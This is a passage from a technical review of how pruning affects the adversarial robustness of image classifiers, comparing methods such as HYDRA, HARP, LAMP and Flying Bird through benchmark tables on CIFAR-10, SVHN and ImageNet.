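| Matrix | Condition number | Lipschitz constant (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| diag(1, 0) | infinite | 1 |
| diag(10, 10) | 1 | 10 |

The matrix diag(1, 0) never lengthens a perturbation, although its condition number is infinite. Removing its row of zeros leaves the row (1, 0), whose condition number is 1. This corresponds to removing a neuron that always outputs zero, which does not change the network's response to an attack.

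The condition number can still indicate a real weakness. If the input to diag(1, 0) is (0.01, 1), the output is (0.01, 0). Adding 0.01 to the first coordinate changes the input by about 1% but doubles the output. The matrix deletes the second coordinate, which held most of the signal, so the attacker has only a small output to overcome. In a classifier, this would appear as a small margin rather than a large Lipschitz constant. Heavy pruning could plausibly harm robustness in this way, but κ alone does not show whether the deleted direction carried useful information.

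Feng and colleagues trained sparse networks with an added penalty, which they call a condition number constraint:

Σ over layers of log( τ + ‖W‖_F² ), with τ = 0.0001

This penalises the size of each layer's weights, not the layer's condition number, κ = σ_max/σ_min. Dividing a matrix by 10 lowers its penalty by up to log 100 ≈ 4.6 but leaves κ unchanged. The penalty's gradient is proportional to W, so its direct effect is to shrink all of a layer's weights by the same percentage. Feng and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that the squared Frobenius norm is at least σ_max². Penalising the norm therefore limits σ_max but sets no lower bound on σ_min.

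Even so, the penalty worked well. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for networks adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255. MAD is a pruning method that uses second-order information about the adversarial loss, and TSCNC is Feng and colleagues' method.

| Method | WideResNet-28-10, 90% sparsity | WideResNet-28-10, 95% sparsity | VGG-16, 90% sparsity | VGG-16, 95% sparsity |
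|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 49.16% | 47.46% | 42.55% | 40.19% |
| MAD | 49.50% | 47.55% | 43.12% | 40.62% |
| TSCNC without the penalty | 49.92% | 45.61% | – | – |
| TSCNC with the penalty | 54.09% | 53.54% | 49.49% | 46.43% |

The comparison with and without the penalty is the most useful, because the methods also differ in how they choose weights. In WideResNet-28-10, the penalty adds 4.2 points at 90% sparsity and 7.9 points at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% sparsity loses 4.3 points without the penalty, but only about half a point with it. The penalty therefore prevents much of the loss at 95% sparsity without adding any weights back.

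Feng and colleagues also report that robust accuracy under PGD rose from 68.68% in a dense WideResNet-28-10 to 72.76% at 90% sparsity. This is hard to reconcile with their main results, which give 57.63% for the same architecture, sparsity and attack. The two experiments appear to use different forms of adversarial training, but that seems unlikely to explain a 15-point gap.

They found that their networks kept lower condition numbers (κ) and had higher robust accuracy than those pruned by the other methods. This correlation makes κ a possible warning sign in heavily pruned networks, but it does not show that κ is the cause. The penalty also acts directly on the norms, and smaller norms could have produced the gain if the margins did not shrink too. Lost capacity would also produce this correlation, since a row of zeros both makes κ infinite and removes a neuron. Savostianova and colleagues'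 low-rank experiments are better evidence that the spread of singular values matters, because they controlled the singular values directly, though they relied mostly on one-step attacks.

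## Whether pruning removes non-robust features or reduces overfitting

Pruning may also improve robustness by changing what a network learns. It could remove weights that detect fragile patterns in the data, or leave too few weights to memorise the training set. Experiments on adversarially trained networks have directly measured pruning's effect on memorisation, but the explanation based on fragile patterns still rests mostly on analogy.

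### Useful patterns that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels y of +1 or −1, they measure two averages over the data:

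usefulness = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) that the perturbation budget allows

A useful, non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero but robust usefulness below zero. It helps classify clean inputs, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

For example, suppose one input value is always 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. A second value is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the two features compare as follows:

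| Input value | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.01, always matches the label | 1.00 | −2.14 |
| ±0.5, matches 90% of the time | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Natural training favours the first value because it predicts the label better. Adversarial training penalises reliance on it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by using an adversarially trained network to remove non-robust features from training images. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until the network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original. Patterns that the robust network ignored then no longer matched the labels. Networks trained naturally on these new images had good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When the images were built from a naturally trained network instead, the resulting networks had almost no robustness.

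They also made a training set in which only non-robust features were useful. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that a normally trained network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images scored 63.3% on the ordinary test set when the new classes were random, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training. When every image of a given class received the same wrong label, relying on the visible content would lead to wrong answers on the test set, but the network still scored 43.7%, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

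These experiments show that non-robust features exist and that networks use them, but not that every adversarial example depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues cite examples by Nakkiran that do not depend on them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful.

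### What would confirm the hypothesis

If non-robust features depend mostly on small weights, magnitude pruning would remove them first and keep the robust ones. A direct test would measure the usefulness and robust usefulness of a network's hidden features before and after pruning. If this is right, magnitude pruning should reduce the influence of non-robust features on the output more than it reduces that of robust features, and more than random pruning with the same retraining does.

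Researchers could also repeat the relabelling experiment with perturbations made for a pruned network. If the pruned network relied less on non-robust features, a new network trained on its relabelled images should do worse on the ordinary test set. No published study appears to have run either test.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) ran a comparable test for adversarial training, using small models and synthetic data in which the non-robust features were known in advance. Adversarial training dropped exactly those features, even in settings where natural training dropped none.

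### Saliency maps and image frequencies

In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, pruned it by magnitude to as much as 70% sparsity, and examined its saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the dense network's 84.2%. Pruning concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, most strongly at 10% or 20% sparsity, depending on the method used to compute the maps.

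Sharper maps fit the hypothesis, because Ilyas and colleagues argue that when a network relies on non-robust features, faithful explanations of it are hard for people to understand. But when Suwal and colleagues extracted the visual concepts that the network used to recognise parachutes, they found that from 30% sparsity onwards these increasingly mixed parachutes with unrelated textures and water scenes. By 70%, most were mixed or irrelevant. They ran no adversarial attacks, so their results do not show whether the lost or merged patterns were robust.

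Other studies have looked at sensitivity to different image frequencies, from low (gradual changes across an image) to high (fine detail). In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) added wave patterns of many frequencies to CIFAR-10 images and tested convolutional networks at 80% sparsity. Conventional pruning raised the error rate at many frequencies, by 10 percentage points in some cases. Lottery-ticket methods, which rewind the weights or the learning rate before retraining, lowered the error rate across much of the frequency range.

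The largest improvements, up to 50 points, came from methods that choose which random weights to keep and never train them. Those networks had no learned features for pruning to remove, so their gains must have another cause.

Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out of Line*, found that these methods helped against high-frequency corruptions such as random noise. They compared several properties of the pruned networks, including the norm of the Jacobian, but none consistently explained the gains. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) reports a similar advantage at 50% sparsity for networks whose connections change during training, particularly under severe high-frequency corruption.

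If non-robust features consist mainly of fine detail, removing them could produce this pattern. But these corruptions aren't designed to fool a particular network. A network that responds little to typical noise can still be very sensitive in one direction, as in the earlier example of the concentrated matrix.

### Whether the same attacks still work

Ilyas and colleagues also use non-robust features to explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. They trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. If pruning removed non-robust features, adversarial examples made for a dense network should mostly fail on its pruned version, which should also be harder to attack directly.

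Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, pruned and retrained LeNet-5 and a CIFAR-10 network with 1.3 million weights. At moderate sparsity, most adversarial examples transferred in both directions between the dense and pruned versions. Examples made for the dense network became slightly less effective against the pruned one around the sparsity at which clean accuracy began to fall. Only examples made for extremely sparse networks stopped working on the dense one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) reports that examples made for a ResNet50 fooled pruned networks, including those of other designs, about as often as their dense originals.

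*Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2022) tested four CIFAR-10 architectures, pruned at compression ratios from 2× to 32×, against transfer and direct attacks. In almost all cases, accuracy on adversarial examples made for the dense network rose with compression and then fell. Under direct PGD attacks, ResNet20 became slightly more robust as compression increased, but the other three showed no clear trend, and no pruning method gave useful protection. Pruning seems to have changed which adversarial examples fooled these networks more than it reduced their overall vulnerability.

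*Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) also suggests that pruned and full networks have different weaknesses, because universal perturbations transferred poorly between them. Its conclusions about robustness differed between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Transfer of adversarial examples is an imperfect test of shared features because a pruned network inherits its surviving weights from the dense one. Zhao and colleagues found that only 7% of DeepFool examples transferred between two LeNet-5 networks with different random starting weights, compared with 60% for their CIFAR-10 network. Some of the transfer between a dense network and its pruned version may therefore come from shared weights.

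### What small weights do

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues also tried deleting the weights with the largest positive gradients of the loss on adversarial examples. These weights varied widely in size, so the method removed many large weights and kept many small ones. This counts against the idea that vulnerability lies mainly in the small weights, although a weight's gradient does not show which feature the weight contributes to. When they applied the method across the whole network, the pruned networks at every compression ratio resisted examples made for the dense network but remained vulnerable to direct attacks.

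Pruning can improve robustness when it targets the features that attacks distort most. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, measured this distortion for each hidden feature and pruned the most distorted ones during adversarial training. Robust and clean accuracy both improved, and the network kept only a fraction of its weights. The researchers also penalised the distortion directly, so pruning may account for only part of the gain. Magnitude pruning does not take distortion into account.

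Sazdar and colleagues used gradient conflict to prune a network to 80% sparsity, and it was more accurate than a dense network under FGSM and PGD attacks at nearly every strength they tried. They suggest that pruning left fewer directions for an attacker to exploit, but acknowledge that conflicting gradients and adversarial vulnerability are different things.

Pruning can also remove patterns that are rare rather than fragile. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reports that pruned networks lose accuracy on unusual examples, many of which people also find hard to classify. The pruned networks were also more sensitive to corruptions and to natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that tend to fool classifiers. A feature that appears in few training images may still be too large for an attack to erase, so losing it can reduce robustness.

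Pruning may also affect robustness by changing how features overlap. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so activating one feature partly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found about twice as much of this interference in non-robust models as in robust ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that robust accuracy fell steadily as more features shared the same number of dimensions. Without superposition, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

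On this account, pruning would improve robustness if it removed features, but reduce it if it removed dimensions and left the same features to share fewer of them. The mixed concepts that Suwal and colleagues saw at high sparsity look more like the harmful case, but the link to pruning is still a conjecture.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that past a certain point in adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. They call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

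*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes the fall to non-robust features. At a lower learning rate, a network can draw more complicated boundaries around individual training images and memorise the non-robust patterns in their attacked versions. These memorised patterns do not carry over to test images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) summarises evidence for another cause, sharp loss landscapes, in which small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. If memorising non-robust features causes the fall, a sparse network might overfit less because it has fewer weights to memorise them with.

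But having too many weights does not fully explain robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks still overfitted, yet their best robust accuracy kept improving with width. They also tried encouraging sparsity with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. A ResNet18 trained this way ended at 47.0% robust accuracy, while stopping training early gave 53.1%.

### Robust Bird and Flying Bird

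Chen and colleagues tested whether sparsity reduces robust overfitting. In one of their two main methods, Robust Bird, they train a dense network on ordinary examples for a few epochs and record after each epoch which weights magnitude pruning would remove. Once that set has almost stopped changing, they remove those weights permanently and train the rest adversarially.

Flying Bird starts with a random mask and changes it during adversarial training. Every 2,000 steps, it deletes some of the smallest weights and restores the same number where the loss has the largest gradient. A variant, Flying Bird+, also adjusts the sparsity. It deletes more weights when the gap between training and validation robustness keeps growing, and restores more when the validation loss stops improving.

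The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. "Best" is the point in training with the highest robust accuracy on separate validation images, and "final" is the end of training. The gap is final robust accuracy on training images minus final robust accuracy on test images. The small dense network has the same number of weights as the networks at 90% sparsity.

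| Network | Weight sparsity | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 51.10% | 43.61% | 38.82 |
| Robust Bird | 80% | 50.18% | 46.10% | 23.37 |
| Flying Bird | 80% | 51.62% | 46.37% | 28.90 |
| Flying Bird+ | 80% | 51.70% | 47.51% | 23.89 |
| Small dense | 0% | 46.81% | 45.48% | 13.86 |
| Robust Bird | 90% | 49.09% | 46.56% | 16.62 |
| Flying Bird | 90% | 50.97% | 48.10% | 20.07 |
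| Flying Bird+ | 90% | 50.88% | 49.27% | 15.16 |

This is direct evidence that sparse networks can overfit less. At 90% sparsity, Flying Bird+ has a final accuracy 5.7 points higher than the dense network's, although its best accuracy is slightly lower. But the dense network's best accuracy, 51.10%, is higher than any sparse network's final accuracy, so early stopping helps the dense network at least as much as sparsity does. Comparing only final accuracies would make the gain look specific to sparsity, when early stopping also provides it.

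The small dense network's final accuracy is 1.9 points higher than the large one's, a third of the gain from Flying Bird+. Having fewer weights therefore reduces overfitting somewhat, but here it also lowers the best accuracy by more than four points. Chen and colleagues conclude that both the number and the arrangement of the weights matter. The sparse networks also kept their full width, which Golubeva and colleagues found helps clean accuracy.

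The sparsity given for Flying Bird+ is only its starting value. At a nominal 80% sparsity, its network needed about half the computation of the Flying Bird network, so it probably ended up sparser.

Results for other networks and datasets, with Flying Bird+ starting at 80% sparsity, were as follows.

| Network and data | Dense, best | Dense, final | Flying Bird+, best | Flying Bird+, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
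| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 26.93% | 19.62% | 26.66% | 23.37% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 20.84% | 15.76% | 20.36% | 19.11% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 48.33% | 42.73% | 48.25% | 45.24% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 22.76% | 18.06% | 22.92% | 19.02% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 54.73% | 46.83% | 55.34% | 46.82% |

In the first four rows, final robust accuracy rises by one to four points, while best accuracy changes by less than half a point. The same pattern held for ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. Robust Bird was less reliable. With VGG-16 at 80% sparsity, it ended about a point below the dense network on CIFAR-10 and slightly below it on CIFAR-100.

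### Why a narrower gap can mislead

Sparsity did not improve the final robust accuracy of WideResNet-34-10, the largest network in the study. At 80% sparsity, the sparse network's best robust accuracy was 0.6 points above the dense network's. At 90%, Flying Bird's best accuracy was 54.27%, half a point below the dense network's, and its final accuracy was 46.16%. Flying Bird+ had a final accuracy of 46.91%, almost the same as the dense network's.

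The gap between training and test robustness still narrowed, from 52.6 points in the dense network to 46.7 with Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity, and by as much as 13.1 points at 90%. Robust accuracy on the training images, calculated by adding this gap to final robust test accuracy, was 99.4% for the dense network, 93.6% at 80% sparsity and about 86% at 90%. The sparse networks fitted the training images less closely but were no more robust on the test images.

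In ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, Flying Bird+ also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy mostly by lowering training accuracy, which accounted for 18.0 of the 23.7 points. Higher test accuracy accounted for the other 5.7.

The number of remaining weights may explain why WideResNet-34-10 behaved differently. It has about 46 million weights, so 90% sparsity leaves about 4.6 million. ResNet-18 has a similar number left at 60% sparsity, where it also gained nothing from Flying Bird and ended at 43.58%, against 43.61% for the dense network. At 80%, with about 2.2 million weights left, ResNet-18 ended almost three points higher. Sparsity may therefore reduce robust overfitting only once few enough weights remain. Testing WideResNet-34-10 beyond 90% sparsity could have checked this, but Chen and colleagues did not do so.

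### Overfitting in naturally trained networks

Robust overfitting cannot directly explain Guo and colleagues' gains, because they trained on ordinary examples. Jordao and Pedrini (2021) make a similar argument for natural training in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*. They report that removing filters or whole layers improved robustness without adversarial training, and they attribute this to lower capacity and less overfitting. Zhao and colleagues likewise describe the preferred sparsity as the point where a network just stops overfitting, but they infer this from accuracy curves.

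Pruning can also make ordinary overfitting worse. *Sparse Double Descent* (2022) describes networks trained on data with some wrong labels, including a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 40% label noise. As sparsity increased, test accuracy fell, recovered, then fell again when too few weights remained. The pattern appeared across several datasets, architectures and pruning methods. These tests measured clean accuracy, so they do not show how pruning affects accuracy under attack.

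## How retraining, pruning method and compression ratio move the turning point

Piras and colleagues pruned a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 with two methods, HARP and PwoA. At 90% sparsity, both pruned networks classified about 45.4% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. At 99%, the HARP network still scored 45.5%, but the PwoA network had fallen to 29.0%. Even for one architecture and one dataset, the turning point therefore depends on how the surviving weights are retrained, which weights survive and how many each layer keeps. The dense network used for comparison also affects whether pruning appears to help.

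### Deleting weights without retraining

In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) studied hardware faults that leave weights stuck at zero. They adversarially trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, removed up to 80% of its weights by magnitude and retrained it. They then set random surviving weights to zero without retraining again. The table gives accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, averaged over five runs.

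| Weights pruned before retraining | After retraining | After faults in 40% of the surviving weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.17% | 60.47% |
| 20% | 92.25% | 71.07% |
| 40% | 91.26% | 81.07% |
| 60% | 92.32% | 78.95% |
| 80% | 89.59% | 54.82% |

With retraining, the pruned network lost less than two points of accuracy under attack at 80% sparsity. Without retraining, random faults in 40% of the unpruned network's weights lowered that accuracy by about 31 points on average, and faults in 80% reduced it to chance. Clean accuracy also collapsed, so the damage was not specific to attacks. Part of the difference arises because the faults deleted weights at random, while pruning removed them by size. The averages after faults are also rough, since the unpruned network's results had a standard deviation of about 30 points between runs.

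A carefully chosen mask can do much better without retraining. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG16 that was trained only on ordinary examples and had 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They searched for the half of its weights that gave the lowest loss on adversarial examples, then deleted the other half and left the remaining weights unchanged. The resulting network had 43.5% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 51.9% for a dense VGG16 with adversarial training. Because the search used adversarial examples, it was itself a form of adversarial training that could only switch weights on or off. Keeping a random half of the weights would hardly have produced this gain.

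Sazdar and colleagues also kept the weights frozen while learning a mask, and found that the best sparsity depended on the data and on how the network was first trained. On unseen kinds of image in PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings, clean accuracy rose from 85.7% in the dense network to 87.8% at 40% sparsity. On wildlife photographs from camera traps, it fell from 54.2% in the dense network to 53.2% at 20% sparsity and 46.4% at 80%. On pictures of office and household objects, the best sparsity was 20% for a network trained with one method and 60% for one trained with another. Although these figures are for clean accuracy, they make a universal turning point for robustness seem less likely.

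### Natural and adversarial retraining

Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Beyond Pruning Criteria*, argue that retraining matters more than the rule for choosing what to prune. They removed channels from several architectures by magnitude, at random, or by more elaborate rules such as the Taylor rule, which estimates how much the loss would change if a channel were removed. They then retrained the networks in the same way. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, with a PGD budget of 8/255.

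| Pruning rule | Computation removed | Retraining | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 0% | – | 62.40% | 9.28% |
| Magnitude | 74.8% | Natural | 57.64% | 8.11% |
| Taylor | 74.8% | Natural | 57.01% | 7.46% |
| Magnitude | 74.8% | Adversarial | 57.56% | 21.25% |
| Taylor | 74.8% | Adversarial | 57.52% | 21.30% |
| Magnitude | 84.0% | Natural | 56.59% | 6.01% |
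| Taylor | 84.0% | Natural | 56.29% | 8.67% |
| Magnitude | 84.0% | Adversarial | 55.76% | 19.78% |
| Taylor | 84.0% | Adversarial | 55.55% | 19.32% |

Adversarial retraining adds 11 to 14 points. The choice of pruning rule changes the result by less than half a point after adversarial retraining and by at most 2.7 points after natural retraining. The pruned networks are all less robust than the dense one after natural retraining, and more than twice as robust after adversarial retraining. The second comparison is not evidence that pruning improves robustness, because the dense network had only natural training.

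Bai and colleagues report slight improvements when they pruned less than half of the weights, and declines in both clean and robust accuracy when they pruned more than 60–70%, whichever pruning rule they used. Retraining could recover most of the loss up to about 50% sparsity, but much less beyond 70%.

Robustness after pruning also depends on the form of adversarial retraining. Two common alternatives to training on PGD examples alone are TRADES, which penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked version, and MART, which gives more weight to misclassified images. With about three quarters of the computation removed from a ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.95% after TRADES, 40.47% after MART and 30.45% after PGD training. The best and worst of three pruning rules compared on the same architecture differed by 0.8 points.

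The absolute figures are harder to trust. Bai and colleagues report 10.96% accuracy for a naturally trained dense ResNet under AutoAttack at 8/255, whereas Mądry and colleagues measured 0.8% for theirs under PGD, which is normally a weaker attack. It is therefore safer to compare Bai and colleagues' results with each other than with other work.

### Learning which weights to keep

HYDRA, the method of Sehwag and colleagues, chooses weights by their effect on the adversarial loss instead of by their size. It starts from an adversarially trained dense network and gives every weight θ a score s, initially

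s = √(6/n) · θ / max|θ|

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron or filter and the maximum is over the layer. Large weights therefore start with high scores in absolute value.

For each batch of images, HYDRA keeps only the weights with the largest absolute scores in each layer, generates adversarial examples against that pruned network and calculates the loss. It then adjusts the scores, but not the weights, to lower the loss. The mask that marks which weights to keep jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so it has no useful gradient. HYDRA therefore calculates the gradient as if the score replaced the mask. The score of a pruned weight still receives a gradient, so it can rise until the weight returns to the network. After 20 epochs, HYDRA fixes the mask and adversarially retrains the remaining weights for another 100.

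For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where the dense network had 51.9% robust accuracy under PGD, the results were as follows.

| Weight sparsity | Magnitude pruning | Learned scores, best random start | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47.7% | 45.2% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 45.2% | 42.5% | 48.7% |
| 99% | 34.1% | 36.8% | 41.7% |

HYDRA is more robust at 95% sparsity than magnitude pruning is at 90%, with half as many weights. Its advantage grows from 1.8 points at 90% sparsity to 7.6 at 99%, although both methods retrain adversarially. Bai and colleagues' conclusion that the pruning rule matters little may therefore hold only while a network has more weights than it needs. HYDRA also depends on how its scores are initialized, and with random initial scores it did worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity.

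Network size matters as well. At 90% sparsity, HYDRA lowered the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by only 0.3 points, a smaller drop than in the narrower WideResNet-28-4.

In *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, Li, Qiu and colleagues instead make weights small before pruning them, using a method called TwinRep. During adversarial training, each weight is the product of two trainable numbers, θ = a·b, and ordinary weight decay pulls both towards zero. Since a² + b² ≥ 2|ab|, this acts much like a penalty on |θ|, which tends to leave many weights close to zero. Partway through training, TwinRep removes the smallest products and continues training the rest. At the end, it multiplies each pair together, so the final network is no larger than usual. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, TwinRep's accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.1% at 90% sparsity and 42.1% at 99%,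 compared with 45.5% and 37.2% for HYDRA. On WideResNet-28-4, the two methods were practically equal.

### Learning how many weights each layer keeps

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. HARP, which Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, introduced, learns the shares along with the scores. Each layer has a trainable number r that determines the share of weights it keeps:

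share kept = m + (1 − m) / (1 + e^(−r))

The minimum share of weights each layer keeps, m, is a tenth of the target share for the whole network, so pruning can't remove a whole layer. At a target of 99% sparsity, every layer keeps at least 0.1% of its weights.

HARP adds a penalty to the adversarial loss to bring the whole network to its target size:

γ · max( weights kept / weights allowed − 1, 0 )

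At 99% sparsity, a VGG16 with 15.3 million weights may keep 153,000. If it currently keeps 306,000, the term multiplied by γ is 1, and the penalty falls to zero when the network keeps only 153,000. HARP starts with a small γ and raises it in steps. For this target, it begins by keeping a tenth of the weights in every layer, so the network can first adapt to mild pruning while the penalty is weak. Like HYDRA, HARP leaves the weights unchanged during this search and retrains them afterwards.

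Zhao and Wressnegger tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under ten-step PGD for networks with PGD training.

| Network | Weight sparsity | Learned layer shares only | Learned scores only | Both (HARP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 99% | 46.64% | 43.69% | 50.36% |
| ResNet18 | 99.9% | 27.54% | 35.92% | 39.39% |
| VGG16 | 99% | 46.74% | 39.80% | 48.71% |
| VGG16 | 99.9% | 28.02% | 34.03% | 37.36% |

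At 99% sparsity, the number of weights left in each layer matters more than which ones they are, but at 99.9%, which weights are left matters more. This is possibly because a layer with so few weights can no longer compensate for a poor selection.

Methods that need much less computation also work well for dividing the weights among layers. Layer-adaptive magnitude pruning (LAMP) scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of all the weights in its layer that are at least as large, then removes the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network. In a layer with weights 3, 2 and 1, the scores are 9/9 = 1, 4/13 ≈ 0.31 and 1/14 ≈ 0.07. A layer with weights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gets the same scores. Ranking the raw weights of the whole network would remove every weight in the second layer before any in the first, but LAMP prunes both equally.

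Using LAMP's per-layer sparsity levels in HYDRA raised VGG16's accuracy under PGD from 41.47% to 47.96% at 99% sparsity, 0.75 percentage points below HARP's 48.71%. Piras and colleagues combined LAMP with plain magnitude pruning and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Network and method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, magnitude alone | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
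| ResNet18, magnitude with LAMP | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| VGG16, magnitude alone | 35.54% | 32.47% | 27.52% |
| VGG16, magnitude with LAMP | 40.12% | 37.81% | 33.07% |

ResNet18 makes its 6.9-point gain at 99% sparsity without any search for a mask. Its score of 36.98% is higher than those of five of the ten more elaborate methods tested at that sparsity.

Poor allocation of weights across layers can produce a collapse that looks like a turning point. At 99.9% sparsity, Bayesian connectivity sampling left only two of the 1,728 weights in VGG16's input layer, and the network performed at chance. When Zhao and Wressnegger started the same method from LAMP's layer shares, accuracy under PGD rose from 10.00% to 30.34% with the same total number of weights. The original failure was effectively layer collapse, so it provides little evidence about how many weights a robust network needs.

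Using LAMP to decide how much to prune from each layer doesn't help on every dataset. On ImageNet, it made HYDRA worse, as did another standard formula. Bai and colleagues instead perturb one layer's weights at a time to raise the adversarial loss, then prune the most from the layers where the loss rises least. On Tiny-ImageNet with the Taylor rule, this gave 20.82% accuracy under PGD with 88.8% of the computation removed, compared with 19.32% for ordinary adversarial retraining with 84.0% removed.

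### Ten methods under the same attack

In the 2025 version of their survey, Piras and colleagues retested the methods whose code they could run, using AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test sets. Ten of these methods support unstructured pruning. The table shows results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for the five that start from an adversarially trained dense network. Robust-ADMM is the weight-pruning method of Ye and colleagues, and PwoA retrains the pruned network to imitate the dense one.

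| Method | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| PwoA | 49.48% | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% |
| Robust-ADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| MAD | 43.50% | 41.10% | 38.96% | 29.26% |

No network here gains from pruning, but the losses develop differently as sparsity rises. HARP loses four points by 90% and then stays level, while PwoA loses another 16 between 90% and 99%. A better method can therefore prevent this further loss, at least up to 99%. The figures for MAD may be too low, because Piras and colleagues' attempt to reproduce its published results fell about five points short.

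HARP's plateau also ends eventually. Zhao and Wressnegger found that ResNet18 networks trained with PGD kept 45.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 99% sparsity but only 34.32% at 99.9%. Their VGG16 networks pruned by HARP to 99.9% were about as robust to PGD attacks as those pruned by MAD to 99%, even though HARP's compression ratio was ten times higher.

On SVHN, the results for ResNet18 look quite different.

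| Method | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 42.08% | 45.39% | 45.95% | 34.42% |
| HYDRA | 44.67% | 44.12% | 45.29% | 34.20% |
| PwoA | 42.08% | 42.66% | 39.50% | 29.58% |

At 95% sparsity, HARP is 3.9 points above its dense baseline on SVHN and 3.8 points below it on CIFAR-10. At 99%, it has collapsed on SVHN but held level on CIFAR-10. The effect of sparsity also depends on the architecture. HARP's VGG16 stays within about half a point of its dense baseline on SVHN up to 99% sparsity. On CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, HYDRA's VGG16 gains a point, while its ResNet18 loses 3.6.

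Some of this variation is probably noise. Piras and colleagues give one figure per network, and they base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10 because several methods had no SVHN version and they had to adapt the code. On SVHN, Flying Bird, Chen and colleagues' method that moves connections during training, scored 39.81% at 90% sparsity, 47.43% at 95% and 41.80% at 99%. A real gain of nearly eight points that appears only at 95% seems unlikely.

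On ImageNet, robust accuracy shows no plateau at these sparsities. Zhao and Wressnegger started from a ResNet50 with 28.79% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. Pruning with HARP reduced this to 22.57% at 90% sparsity and 11.24% at 99%, and pruning with HYDRA reduced it slightly further. A ResNet50 classifying 1,000 classes may have much less spare capacity than a ResNet18 classifying ten, but the shorter retraining, 25 epochs instead of 100, may also have contributed.

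### Why the dense baseline matters

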